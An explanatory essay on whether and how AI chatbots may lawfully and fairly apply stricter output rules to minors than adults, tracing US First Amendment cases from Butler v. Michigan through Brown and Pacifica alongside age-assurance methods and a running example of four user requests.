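# Justifying stricter AI output rules for minors than for adults

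## What does it mean to give minors stricter rules than adults?

Under age-tiered output rules, an AI system answers the same request differently depending on whether it treats the user as a minor or an adult. A minor is usually a person under 18, though lawmakers sometimes set a lower age. Louisiana's law on social media accounts, for example, covers users under 16. Age limits are common. Texas, like many US states, requires proof of age to buy alcohol, tobacco or fireworks or to get a tattoo, as Justice Clarence Thomas noted in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a U.S. Supreme Court decision about age checks on pornography sites. Speech is a harder case because the US Constitution protects both speaking and receiving speech. American courts have spent about seventy years deciding how far a legislature may limit what minors read, watch and hear without also limiting adults.

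Chatbots raise the problem again, on a large scale. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 16% said they had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Many more said they had used one to search for information (57%) or for schoolwork (54%).

### Four requests from two users

Suppose that a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old each send the same four messages to a general-purpose chatbot:

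1. a request for a sexually explicit story;
2. a request for a graphically violent story, with nothing sexual in it;
3. a question about how contraception works and where to get it;
4. a message in which the user admits to thinking about suicide.

Treating the two users differently is easiest to justify for the explicit story. American law has long let states keep some sexual material from minors that adults may have. It has no such tradition for violence, although many parents would object to the violent story as much as to the explicit one. The contraception question is about sex, but the user wants health information, and a 15-year-old may need it more urgently than a 35-year-old who already knows the answer. The fourth message is hardly a request for material. Refusing to answer it protects nobody, so a stricter rule for minors has to mean a different kind of reply, such as a firmer push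 toward a crisis line or a trusted adult.

Strictness can therefore take more than one form. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, separates "blocking", which shuts minors out of a service or a class of content, from "safer defaults", which keep them inside the service on different settings. It treats gambling and pornography sites as typical cases of blocking and places AI chatbots mostly under safer defaults, but notes that the two categories are not always sharp. With a chatbot, for example, the 15-year-old may keep the account on gentler settings and still find the explicit story blocked. Minors have less reason to get around a default that does not spoil the service for them than to get around a block on something they want.

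### Whose interests conflict

Minors have an interest both in being protected and in learning. The Supreme Court counts their physical and psychological well-being among the interests important enough to justify some limits on speech. It has reasoned that minors are more susceptible than adults to harm from explicit material and less able to see what part it plays in a larger work. The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, calls the digital world "not optional for most children" because they find education and health services there. The line appears in the Federal Trade Commission's *Laws to Protect Children* (2026), workshop slides on the US consumer-protection agency's website. In the contraception question, the two interests belong to the same person and may conflict.

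Parents have a claim of their own, but they often lack the facts to act on it. CBS News reported in *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* that 64% of teenagers in the Pew survey used chatbots, while 51% of parents said their teenager did. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), a decision about violent video games, Justice Antonin Scalia was wary of the argument that government rules can act on parents' behalf. He wrote that a state can perhaps help enforce a ban that a parent has actually made, for instance by requiring concert promoters to turn away children whose parents have forbidden them to attend. But he thought a law that keeps every child out until a parent consents imposes the government's authority and leaves the parent only a veto. A blanket ban on chatbots answering children's questions about contraception frankly would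 help parents who object to such answers, but it would override some parents who would be glad of them.

Stricter rules for minors can burden adults in two ways. The system may misclassify a 35-year-old as a minor and withhold an explicit story, or it may require an identity document or a face scan before providing it. Some adults will refuse, and they have more reason to when their questions are more private.

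Finally, the rules may affect the company's own expression. The Supreme Court has held that online platforms express themselves when they choose which views to carry, according to *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026), a legal survey by the Congressional Research Service. A developer seems to make a comparable choice when it trains its chatbot to write or refuse violent fiction. The analogy is imperfect because a platform selects among posts that people wrote, while a chatbot composes new text on request.

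### What the First Amendment governs

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds governments at every level and covers statutes as well as informal acts, such as a public school's rule or a single prosecution. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) explains that it does not ordinarily bind private companies. A 15-year-old has no First Amendment claim against a chatbot company that decides on its own to refuse violent stories to everyone under 18. If a state legislature orders the same refusal, the company and its users may have claims against the state. It is harder to separate a company's own decision from government action when officials pressure the company in private, because the amendment also bars the government from coercing private parties into suppressing other people's speech.

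Whether a government may impose a rule on an AI company is a separate question from whether the company may fairly choose to adopt it. If a court strikes down a statute, companies are still free to adopt the same rule as their own policy. But a company's legal freedom to refuse a request does not make the refusal fair to the person who asked.

When a government restricts speech, a court looks at what kind of speech it is. The First Amendment does not protect a few historical categories, including obscenity, defamation, fraud and incitement, and the government may generally ban them. Other speech is protected, even if it is unpleasant. Legislators cannot add a category because they think some kind of speech does more harm than good, and in *Brown* the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an attempt to do so for violent games. Of the four requests, only the explicit story comes close to an unprotected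 category, and it may do so only for the 15-year-old, because material can be obscene for minors even when adults have a right to it (lawyers call this variable obscenity).

The court also considers whether the law restricts speech because of its subject or message, which would make the law content-based. A statute that forbade chatbots to write violent stories for minors would be content-based. A statute that closed all chatbots to minors after midnight, regardless of topic, would look content-neutral, but exemptions can make such a law content-based. Virginia limited minors to one hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changed the limit, and it exempted services devoted mainly to news, sports or entertainment. A federal trial court held that the exemptions made the law content-based because they favored some subjects over others.

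### The levels of scrutiny

These two inquiries usually settle how hard a court will test the law. There are three main levels.

| Level | Usual trigger | What the law must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A content-based law on protected speech | Serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means | A ban on selling violent video games to minors |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A content-neutral law on speech | Serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | A limit on how loudly a band may play in a public park |
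| Rational basis review | A law that restricts only unprotected speech | Be a rational way to serve a legitimate interest | A ban on selling material that is obscene even for adults |

The level of scrutiny often decides the case, because it settles who has to prove what. If a state bans violent chatbot stories for minors, strict scrutiny requires it to identify an actual problem and show that nothing milder would solve it. The ban fails if a control that parents can switch on would work as well. Governments rarely pass this test. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state must still point to a real harm, but it need not pick the mildest remedy. Under rational basis review, it needs no studies, because a court upholds the law if it can reasonably conceive of facts that would justify it. This difference matters a great deal for chatbots, which are too new for anyone to have followed their young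 users into adulthood.

Laws do not sort into levels of scrutiny as neatly as a table suggests. Courts typically apply intermediate scrutiny to advertising restrictions, even though these are often content-based. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that for laws that mainly regulate conduct and burden speech only incidentally, the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational basis review. So lawyers on both sides spend much of their effort arguing about which level applies.

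### Minors' own rights, and who may assert them

Protecting children can conflict with minors' own speech rights as well as with the rights of adults. Writing for a majority of the Court, Scalia quoted an earlier decision that minors enjoy a "significant measure" of First Amendment protection. He added that a state's duty to shield them from harm gives it no "free-floating power" over the ideas they meet. He asked readers to imagine a law that made it a crime to admit anyone under 18 to a political rally, or to church, without a parent's prior consent. Thomas dissented, arguing that the freedom of speech does not include a right to reach minors while bypassing their parents. Scalia replied that no state or federal case supported that position.

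Minors may have rights that courts never consider. Technology companies and their trade groups bring most of the lawsuits over minors' access to online platforms, and trial courts have differed over whether laws limiting that access restrict the platforms' speech, the users' speech or both. In 2026 two judges of a federal appeals court, ruling on an Ohio law that required parental consent, held that the platforms could not assert the rights of their minor users and had to rely on their own. If other courts agree, a 15-year-old's interest in an answer about contraception may not be argued in court unless a 15-year-old, or someone with standing to speak for one, sues.

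### Challenging a whole law or one use of it

Suppose a state forbids chatbots from giving minors any "sexual content". The ban covers explicit stories and may also cover answers about contraception. A company could bring an as-applied challenge, arguing that the state may not enforce the law against answers about contraception. If it wins, the state can still enforce the ban on explicit stories. The company could instead bring a facial challenge, arguing that the law is invalid as written. If that succeeds, the state can no longer enforce the law against anyone.

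A facial challenge is much harder to win than an as-applied challenge. Outside free speech law, the challenger must usually show that the law is invalid in every application. In speech cases, the Supreme Court allows an easier route called an overbreadth claim, in which the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, measured against its plainly legitimate ones. This still requires working out everything the law covers and weighing the unconstitutional applications against the legitimate ones. A statute on "chatbots" might cover a homework tutor, a shop's customer-service assistant and a companion chatbot (one that people use for an ongoing personal or emotional relationship), and the balance could differ for each. Reports that a court "upheld" a law for minors often mean only that a facial challenge failed. Other litigants may still succeed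 with an as-applied challenge later, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

### Establishing a user's age

To apply different rules to minors and adults, a chatbot needs some way to tell them apart. Methods for doing this are called age assurance. The simplest is self-declaration, where the user types a birthdate or ticks a box, but anyone can lie. Age verification checks the user's age against proof, such as an identity document or a bank record. Age inference estimates age without proof, using the user's face, voice, behavior or what they say in conversation.

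Terms for age checks vary, which causes trouble when people compare laws. The 5Rights Foundation's *ISO/IEC 27566-1*, a summary of the international standard of that name, lists age verification, estimation and inference as separate approaches. Rescorla and colleagues use "inference" only for conclusions from records tied to a person's identity, and call a guess from a photograph "estimation". They also warn that "inference" confuses people, since engineers use the word for running any AI model. The Congressional Research Service's *Identifying Minors Online* (2026) uses "age verification" for every method, including ticking a box.

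A system can ask users to prove their age or estimate it from their behavior. According to the Congressional Research Service, more than 90% of Americans aged 35 to 79 hold a driver's license, compared with about 1.7% of those aged 14 and 15. Asking for a license therefore shows who can prove they are an adult, but it cannot show that someone is 15, and adults without papers are treated as minors. Estimating age from behavior requires less of the user, but Rescorla and colleagues consider it unsuitable as a primary method because it cannot establish age on first contact. In the running example, if the message about suicide is a user's first, the system has very little else to go on.

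Every method of telling minors from adults treats some adults as minors (false minors) and some minors as adults (false adults). How much harm an error does depends on the request. A false adult who asks about contraception gets a useful answer, but one who asks for an explicit story gets what the rule was meant to withhold. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no technically feasible system could keep all minors from restricted material without also blocking large numbers of adults. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many errors of each kind to accept.

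## When can the law keep material from minors that adults may have?

Michigan once tried to keep some books from children by banning their sale to everyone. Its penal code made it a crime to sell a book with obscene or immoral language that tended to corrupt the morals of youth. A judge fined a man named Butler $100 for selling one to a police officer in Detroit. It was no defense that the officer was an adult, because the crime depended on what the book might do to a young reader.

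The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Butler v. Michigan*, in an opinion by Justice Felix Frankfurter (1957). Michigan argued that it was protecting the young by keeping the general public from books that adults could handle. Frankfurter replied that this was "to burn the house to roast the pig", because it left adults reading "only what is fit for children". Michigan had a separate statute against selling corrupting material to minors, as the state's lawyer told the justices. The prosecutor had not used it, so the Court did not decide whether it was valid.

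*Butler* ruled out a single child-safe standard for all readers but left open what a state could do with a law aimed only at sales to children. A statute that made chatbots refuse explicit stories to all users because some are 15 would have the same fault as Michigan's law, at least for stories that are not obscene for adults.

### A second standard for minors

Eleven years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), New York defended a law that avoided the flaw in Michigan's by distinguishing between minors and adults. The law made it a crime to knowingly sell anyone under 17 pictures of nudity that were "harmful to minors". In October 1965, Ginsberg, who ran a stationery shop and lunch counter on Long Island, sold a 16-year-old boy two "girlie" magazines on each of two days. A judge convicted him and suspended the sentence. The magazines were not obscene for adults,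 and he could lawfully have sold the same copies to a customer of 17.

Ginsberg argued that a citizen's freedom to read about sex could not depend on age. He compared the New York law to statutes the Court had struck down, including a Nebraska ban on teaching children German. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, rejected the comparison. Obscenity already lay outside the First Amendment, and in his view New York had merely adjusted the definition for minors, a doctrine known as variable obscenity.

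Brennan identified two interests that justified the law. The first was supporting parents, who are mainly responsible for raising their children and may need the law's help. New York left the final choice to parents, who could still buy the magazines for their children. The second was the state's own interest in the well-being of its youth, which matters most when no parent is there to supervise.

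Brennan required very little evidence that the magazines did any harm, only that the legislature's belief in the harm be "not irrational". New York's legislators had declared that such material was a basic factor in impairing young people's moral development. Brennan thought it "very doubtful" that this was an accepted scientific fact. Studies had neither proved nor disproved that obscenity harmed the young, and he did not require legislators to wait for certainty. He also cited a psychiatrist, Willard Gaylin, who reported that some colleagues thought reading pornography was unlikely in itself to hurt a child. They worried more about adults openly permitting it, because permission implies approval.

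This reasoning is somewhat circular. The legislature removes the material's protection by defining it as obscene for minors, and then needs hardly any proof of harm because the material is unprotected. If a state could use the same method on any subject, minors would have few speech rights left, so it matters a great deal whether the method applies only to sexual material.

Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the result, gave a reason that may apply beyond sexual material. He argued that the First Amendment protects a society of free choice, which requires people who are able to choose. A state could decide that a child, like someone in a captive audience, sometimes lacks that ability. He limited the point to "precisely delineated areas" but did not say which ones.

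The New York law covered only knowing sales, and it excused an honest mistake about the buyer's age if the seller had made a reasonable attempt to find out. That is a modest requirement for a shopkeeper, who can see the customer, but a website cannot see its users. The Supreme Court returned to this problem in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025).

### The obscenity test, adapted to minors

New York had built its definition on the adult obscenity test of the 1960s, which the Court replaced in *Miller v. California* (1973). Under *Miller*, an obscenity law may cover only "hard core" sexual material that the statute specifically describes, such as patently offensive depictions of sexual acts. The material must also meet all three parts of a further test, and legislatures adapt each part by applying it to minors. In *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick*, a federal appeals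 court decision about arcade games, Judge Richard Posner (2001) quoted an Indianapolis ordinance that did this.

| Part of the test | For adults, under *Miller* | For minors, in the Indianapolis ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex | The work appeals predominantly to minors' prurient interest in sex |
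| Offensiveness | The work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way | The work is patently offensive by adults' standards of what is suitable for people under 18 |
| Value | The work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | The work as a whole lacks such value for people under 18 |

The change to the first part accounts for material that can arouse a teenager's curiosity but leave an adult unmoved. The second part still relies on adults' judgment, but now about what is suitable for minors. Brennan saw this as giving parents a role in setting the standard. Under the third part, a work with serious value for adults can still fail if it has none for minors.

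The third part has also become easier for the government to satisfy. New York's 1965 law covered only material that was "utterly without redeeming social importance for minors", so a little social importance was enough to exempt a magazine. Under the wording taken from *Miller*, a magazine needs serious value to be exempt. In 1975 the Court said it had not yet decided how *Miller* affected the New York formula, but legislatures adopted the newer wording.

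The adapted test treats two of the four requests from the running example differently. An answer about contraception does not appeal to a prurient interest, and it has scientific value for a 15-year-old, so it fails at least two parts of the test. The explicit story could satisfy all three. New York's law covered detailed narratives as well as pictures, although the judge convicted Ginsberg only for pictures. The result would depend heavily on the story, since a coming-of-age story with one frank scene may have serious value as a whole. With a chatbot, it is also unclear what counts as the whole, because a user can ask for a long story one scene at a time. A court might examine a single reply or the entire conversation, and that choice could change the result.

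### One standard for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old

Minors differ widely as readers. A coming-of-age story may have real value for a 17-year-old and none for a 7-year-old. A legal standard set for the youngest denies older teenagers material that suits them, which repeats Michigan's mistake on a smaller scale, while one set for the oldest permits much that most parents would keep from a 7-year-old.

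The defendant in *Ginsberg* never contested the line at 17, so the case did not settle the matter. The issue came up again in *Brown*, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision on California's violent video game law. California's lawyer offered to read "minors" as those just short of 18. Justice Samuel Alito rejected that reading because nothing in the statute or in state court decisions supported it, and federal judges cannot rewrite state laws. He thought that treating all minors as one group made the law vaguer, because a game maker could not tell which minors a game had to be suitable for. Justice Stephen Breyer answered that the New York law in *Ginsberg* had not distinguished between young children and older teenagers either, and the Court had upheld it.

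Breyer's point suggests that a legislature may use one standard for sexual material, but not that one standard fits minors of all ages well. Basing it on older teenagers seems better, because parents can always be stricter with a 7-year-old, while a 17-year-old cannot easily get around a statute. The video game industry avoids the problem by using separate ratings, including ones for players aged 10 and over, for teenagers and for those aged 17 and over. A chatbot company could also write several sets of rules if it could tell its users' ages that precisely.

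### Nudity that is not erotic

A case about a drive-in cinema in Jacksonville, Florida, settled that *Ginsberg* does not let states keep minors from everything that shows a naked body. The city banned drive-ins from showing bare breasts, buttocks or pubic areas on any screen visible from a public street. In 1972 it charged Richard Erznoznik, the cinema's manager, for showing *Class of '74*, an R-rated film that young people could see with a parent or guardian.

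In *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975), the city defended an ordinance restricting nudity in films partly as a way to protect children. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that a city can control what reaches the young more strictly than what reaches adults, but this ordinance would have banned a film showing a baby's buttocks, the body of a war victim or bathers on a beach. Powell wrote that not all nudity is obscene, even for minors, because obscene material must be erotic in some significant way. If speech is neither obscene for minors nor unlawful for another valid reason, the government may not suppress it "solely to protect the young" from ideas or images that legislators consider unsuitable.

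Chief Justice Warren Burger stressed in dissent that the screen was enormous and hard to ignore, that passers-by would miss hardly any message if it were hidden because they saw the pictures without sound, and that the owner could have shielded it from the street. Those arguments are reasonable for unwanted displays, but they have less force when someone asks for the material, as a chatbot user does. If a state banned chatbots from showing minors any nudity, the ban would cover the anatomical drawings that help explain contraception, and Powell's reasoning would count heavily against it.

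Powell wrote in a footnote that a minor's age is a significant factor in whether the minor can choose independently. This leaves some room for stricter rules for young children than for teenagers, but he did not say how much.

### Posner on minors' access to ideas

Legislators next tried to extend the method to violence. In 2000 Indianapolis restricted arcade games that were "harmful to minors", a term its ordinance applied to graphic violence as well as strong sexual content. Minors could play them only with a parent or guardian present, and larger arcades had to put the machines behind a partition. A trial judge let the ordinance stand because the city had a reasonable basis for thinking it would protect children. Posner, writing for the appeals court, held that the city needed more than a reasonable basis.

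Posner first distinguished sex from violence. He argued that the law punishes obscenity mainly because it offends people, so prosecutors need not prove that it harms anyone. Indianapolis, by contrast, claimed that violent games made children aggressive, and nobody would find the cartoonish zombies in its main example, *The House of the Dead*, offensive in the way that a photograph of a real beheading is. The city therefore had to show that the games caused harm. By the same reasoning, if people stopped finding obscenity offensive and the state kept the ban because obscenity supposedly harmed its readers, Posner said the state would need compelling evidence of that harm too.

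Posner also argued that minors need access to ideas so they can form political views before they become eligible to vote at 18. Otherwise, their minds will be blank when they first go to the polls. He thought children raised in an "intellectual bubble" were unlikely to become independent-minded adults, and he pointed to the fanaticism of young German soldiers who had come through the Hitler Youth as a warning about governments that control what children learn. Because the right to vote belongs to the 18-year-old and not to the parents, he concluded that parents' right to enlist the state's help in screening out ideas must also have limits.

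This argument is most persuasive for news, history and politics, and for older teenagers who will vote soon. It is weaker for a 7-year-old and for a game about shooting zombies. Posner tried to extend it to such cases by pointing out the violence in the *Odyssey*, *War and Peace* and fairy tales. He argued that shielding children from all of it until they turned 18 would leave them "unequipped to cope with the world as we know it". This claim is as much about upbringing as about law, and he cited no research for it. But he was right to distrust the alternative, which is to let officials decide which violent stories have educational value. Geoffrey Stone (2007), in *Sex, Violence, and the First Amendment*, called Posner's opinion the definitive one against censoring violent games.

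### Why violent games were different

California's law, passed in 2005, barred shops from selling or renting certain violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. It covered games in which players could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. Under a test borrowed from obscenity law, the game also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", be patently offensive by the community's standards for minors, and lack serious value for them. The drafters hoped that courts would treat a statute written like New York's just as leniently.

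The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down 7–2, though only four other justices joined Scalia's opinion. Scalia wrote that obscenity covers only sexual conduct. The Court had already refused in 1948 to extend it to stories of "bloodshed and lust". Unlike New York, which had adjusted the boundary of an existing category of unprotected speech, California wanted to create a new category only for children. Scalia might have been more receptive if the country had a tradition of keeping violent stories from children, but he said it had none and cited Hansel and Gretel baking their captor in an oven. New York's legislature did vote in the 1950s to ban the sale of certain comic books to minors, but Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed the bill as unconstitutional.

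California therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, under which uncertainty about harm counted against the state. An unproven link to harm had been enough in *Ginsberg*, but in *Brown* Scalia wrote that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

### What the studies showed

California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues, and Scalia called the effects they found minuscule. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". In others, children felt more aggressive or made louder noises for a few minutes afterwards.

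The comparison with other media weakened California's case even more. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effect sizes for violent games were "about the same" as for violence on television. He also acknowledged that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, a *Sonic the Hedgehog* game rated suitable for everyone, and a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these. Scalia concluded that the law covered too little to be a serious response to the problem, and that this alone was enough to defeat it.

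Breyer read the research differently. He cited experiments in which people randomly assigned to a violent game later showed more signs of aggression than those given a nonviolent one. He also cited studies that followed young players over time, as well as a 2010 review that called violent games a causal risk factor for long-term harm. The American Academy of Pediatrics had stated in 2009 that heavy exposure could increase physical aggression in as little as three months. Breyer listed studies on both sides in two appendixes and conceded that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to say who was right. He would have deferred to the legislature and the medical associations.

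Scalia treated the concession as decisive, because a state cannot satisfy strict scrutiny if even a sympathetic judge is unsure about the evidence. The two justices disagreed more about which side should lose when the science is unsettled than about any single study. That question may decide a case about chatbots, because a state that wants to ban violent chatbot stories for minors will have few long-term studies to offer, and research on games will help only if its findings also apply to text.

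### Shops that already refused

The game industry rated its own products, and its retailers' association encouraged shops not to sell M-rated games, meant for players aged 17 and over, to younger customers without a parent's consent. The Federal Trade Commission sent young shoppers to test how well this worked. It reported in 2004 that 69% of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 could buy an M-rated game. By 2009 about 20% of those under 17 could, though at one large national chain nearly half could.

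Scalia thought the remaining gap too small to justify a law. He noted that some gap is unavoidable, since about 18% of retailers in a 2005 study still sold alcohol to people below the drinking age, and he wrote that the government does not have a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of improvement. But Alito pointed out that the industry had adopted its ratings under threat of federal regulation, which the decision might largely remove. Breyer feared that shops would return to their 2004 practices.

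If an AI company's own rules for teenagers are effective, a court may see them as a less restrictive alternative that makes a statute unnecessary. If the company later relaxes them, the state has a stronger case for a statute, but it has to start again with new evidence.

### Interactivity

California argued that games were special because the player takes part in the violence and decides how it ends. Scalia answered that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books had been deciding the plot since at least 1969. The rest of his answer relied on Posner, who had argued in the Indianapolis case that all good literature is interactive because it draws readers in and makes them identify with the characters. Posner had also noted that the two studies before him did not show that interactivity, rather than violent images, made players feel aggressive.

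Alito thought this reasoning was too hasty. He compared a reader of *Crime and Punishment* with a player who gives the killer his own face, decides to kill, swings an imaginary ax and hears the victim cry out. He wrote that the two experiences will not be the same for most people. He added that a printed book can offer far fewer paths through the story than a game can. Breyer thought games could teach violence because they teach well in general, which is why the armed forces use them for training.

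Alito's example describes the experience of playing more convincingly, but it does not show that playing does more harm. The same dispute would arise over chatbots, because a chatbot's violent story is only words, like a novel, yet the user can play the killer, choose every move and get an answer to each one. Under the majority's reasoning, this interactivity alone would not take the story outside the First Amendment, but Alito would want to know more about the technology before deciding.

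### Whether the law helped parents

California's law still let parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles give a child any game. Alito and Breyer thought this made it like the New York law in *Ginsberg*, which had supported parents without overruling them. Breyer added that 5.3 million grade-school children of working parents were regularly home alone, which meant many parents could not supervise their children themselves.

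Scalia argued that the exemption weakened the state's case. If the games were truly dangerous, it made little sense to let an aunt approve them, especially when the shop did not have to check that she was an aunt. He also doubted that a state may punish a seller merely because some parents might object. Many parents do not mind, and for their children the law enforced only "what the State thinks parents ought to want". This objection applies to *Ginsberg* too, since some parents in 1965 surely did not care about girlie magazines. But New York was restricting material that the Court classed as unprotected for minors, so its law did not have to match parents' wishes closely.

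Thomas relied on history for his view that speakers have no right to bypass parents. He cited many examples of parental authority around the time of the founding, from Puritan household government to Thomas Jefferson's letters dictating his daughter's daily schedule. Most of his evidence shows parents controlling what their children read, and less of it shows the state punishing outsiders for what they told children. Colonial Massachusetts did, however, forbid tavern keepers to entertain children without their parents' consent.

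### What *Brown* left unresolved

Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts voted against California for a narrower reason. They thought the law was too vague because Americans have no settled view of when an interest in violence becomes "deviant" or "morbid". The longer history of laws on sexual material has helped to shape shared expectations about it. The two justices expressed no opinion on whether a better-drafted law could survive. The majority's rule still binds lower courts, but their opinion gives legislators some reason to try again.

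Breyer argued that the result was odd because a state could forbid selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which he binds, gags, tortures and kills a woman, unless she is also topless. His solution was to read *Ginsberg* as a case about protecting children, whereas Scalia read it as a case about obscenity. Breyer noted that the Court had later described *Ginsberg* as resting on a compelling interest in protecting children.

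Scalia's reading draws a clear boundary, and without one, little would seem to stop a legislature from declaring other subjects harmful. But Breyer was right that the boundary does not depend on how harmful the material is. The evidence in 1968 that girlie magazines harmed minors was no better than the evidence in 2011 that violent games did, and arguably worse.

### Self-harm and other non-sexual dangers

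Recent state laws deal with content that promotes self-harm. Such content is usually not sexual, so *Ginsberg* does not cover it, and a law that singles it out is content-based on its face. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have said that the First Amendment likely bars laws requiring platforms to remove content because of its subject or viewpoint, while content-neutral rules on a platform's design may face an easier test.

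Arkansas made platforms liable for content promoting self-harm. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the state in federal trial court in *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025). Preventing young people's suicides is plainly a compelling interest under *Brown*, but the means are harder to justify. A platform that faces damages has a reason to remove anything that might count as promoting self-harm, which could include a survivor's account of an attempt or a frank discussion among teenagers trying to stop hurting themselves. A legislature would have to define "promoting" narrowly enough to exclude such speech and show that the material it did cover caused harm.

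Liability also fits some kinds of speech better than others. It is better suited to a message urging a particular child to die than to a novel in which a character dies. *Brown* concerned entertainment sold to the public, so the majority had no reason to consider encouragement aimed at an individual. That distinction will matter for laws on chatbots and self-harm, because a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described how he or she feels.

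Texas's SCOPE Act required certain online services to filter out content promoting dangers such as self-harm and eating disorders for minors. The services had to judge material before any child was harmed, whereas a lawsuit usually comes afterward. Like the Jacksonville ordinance, a filter that works by topic will block helpful material along with harmful material. For example, a 15-year-old looking for advice about a friend's eating disorder may use the same words as one looking for tips on starving.

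The courts blocked the Texas duty, and in July 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, affirmed the injunction because federal law preempts, or displaces, the state rule. The ruling therefore does not establish that the First Amendment forbids a duty to filter self-harm content. Congress could change that federal law, and a court would then have to decide how much evidence of harm the state needs.

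## Why could broadcasters be confined to late-night hours?

Everyone with a radio receives the same signal at the same time, so a station cannot refuse minors while serving adults, as a shopkeeper selling magazines can. American regulators therefore allow stations to air indecent material only during safe-harbor hours, now 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., when fewer children are listening. The rule also burdens adults, and the First Amendment protects indecent speech, though not obscenity. Courts accepted that burden because of how radio and television reach people, but they were much less willing to accept it for telephone and cable services.

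### Carlin at two in the afternoon

On October 30, 1973, at about 2 p.m., a New York radio station owned by the Pacifica Foundation played "Filthy Words", a 12-minute recording by the comedian George Carlin. Carlin listed the words nobody could say on the public airwaves, then repeated them in many combinations. The station played the recording during a program about attitudes to language and warned listeners beforehand. A man who had heard it in the car with his young son complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, and Pacifica knew of no other complaint.

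A federal statute first passed in 1927 forbids "obscene, indecent, or profane language" on the radio. The FCC took "indecent" to mean language that describes sexual or excretory activities or organs in a patently offensive way, at times when children may well be listening. Language can be indecent under this definition without being sexually arousing. The agency found the broadcast indecent but imposed no penalty. It put the order in the station's file so that it could consider it if more complaints came in.

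The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that order by five votes to four in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). Justice John Paul Stevens relied on two features of broadcasting. It comes into the home, where people have the strongest claim to be left alone, and reaches them without warning because they constantly tune in and out. Stevens wrote that telling an offended listener to switch off was like telling the victim of an assault to run away after the first blow. Children can also easily hear broadcasts, even if they are too young to read. Stevens did not need the FCC's further argument that frequencies are scarce and the government must ration them.

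Justice Powell, whose vote was necessary for the majority, explained most clearly why the time of day mattered. Bookshops and cinemas can exclude children while still admitting adults, but for most of the day a broadcaster "cannot reach willing adults without also reaching children". Powell thought adults lost little, since they could buy Carlin's record, go to his shows or perhaps hear him late at night. He declined to join the part of Stevens's opinion that ranked Carlin's words as speech of low value, and only three justices endorsed it. The decision therefore depends more on the medium and the presence of children than on any judgment about the value of Carlin's words.

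The Court also kept the decision narrow. Stevens compared the broadcast to a nuisance, which may be "a right thing in the wrong place", like a pig in a parlor. He left open whether a single expletive would justify a penalty and whether a station could play the monologue late in the evening.

### The dissenters' radio has an off switch

Four justices thought that "indecent" in the statute meant only "obscene", and that the FCC therefore had no power over Carlin's monologue. Two of them, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, also addressed the constitutional question. Brennan argued that people who switch on a radio choose to listen in on a public discussion. They can turn it off if they dislike what they hear, and he thought a moment's discomfort was worth accepting so that willing listeners could hear the broadcast.

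Brennan's argument about children is harder to answer. Brennan, who had written the majority opinion in *Ginsberg*, noted that under *Erznoznik* only erotic material could be obscene even for minors, and Carlin's monologue was plainly not erotic. He concluded that the Court was keeping from adults something the government could not constitutionally keep even from children. He thought this was worse than the Michigan law in *Butler*, which at least concerned books the state might have been able to deny to minors.

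Powell replied that coarse language could degrade and harm a child as much as many erotic pictures, but he cited no research. In *The Story of FCC v Pacifica Foundation*, Samaha (2010) calls the evidence behind the FCC's mission to protect children questionable and says Carlin's routine was tame compared with what anyone could find by 2010. Brennan added that some parents might want their children to hear Carlin take the mystery out of the words. Those parents could still play the record at home, so they lost less than he implied, but the order did nothing to support their authority.

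### How the hours moved

For nine years after *Pacifica*, the FCC acted only against repeated use of words nearly identical to Carlin's, and broadcasters assumed that anything after 10 p.m. was safe. In 1987 it began objecting to other sexual material, including two programs that had aired after 10 p.m. This led to a long dispute over the hours in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Action for Children's Television, a group that campaigned for better children's programs, joined broadcasters and civil liberties groups in challenging the restrictions.

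| Proposed by | Hours open to indecent material | What the D.C. Circuit did |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, 1987 | Midnight to 6 a.m., as its "current thinking" | Sent the matter back in 1988 for lack of evidence |
| Congress, 1988 | None | Suspended the ban in 1989 and struck it down in 1991 |
| Congress, 1992 | Midnight to 6 a.m., but from 10 p.m. for public stations that signed off by midnight | Replaced it in 1995 with 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. for every station |

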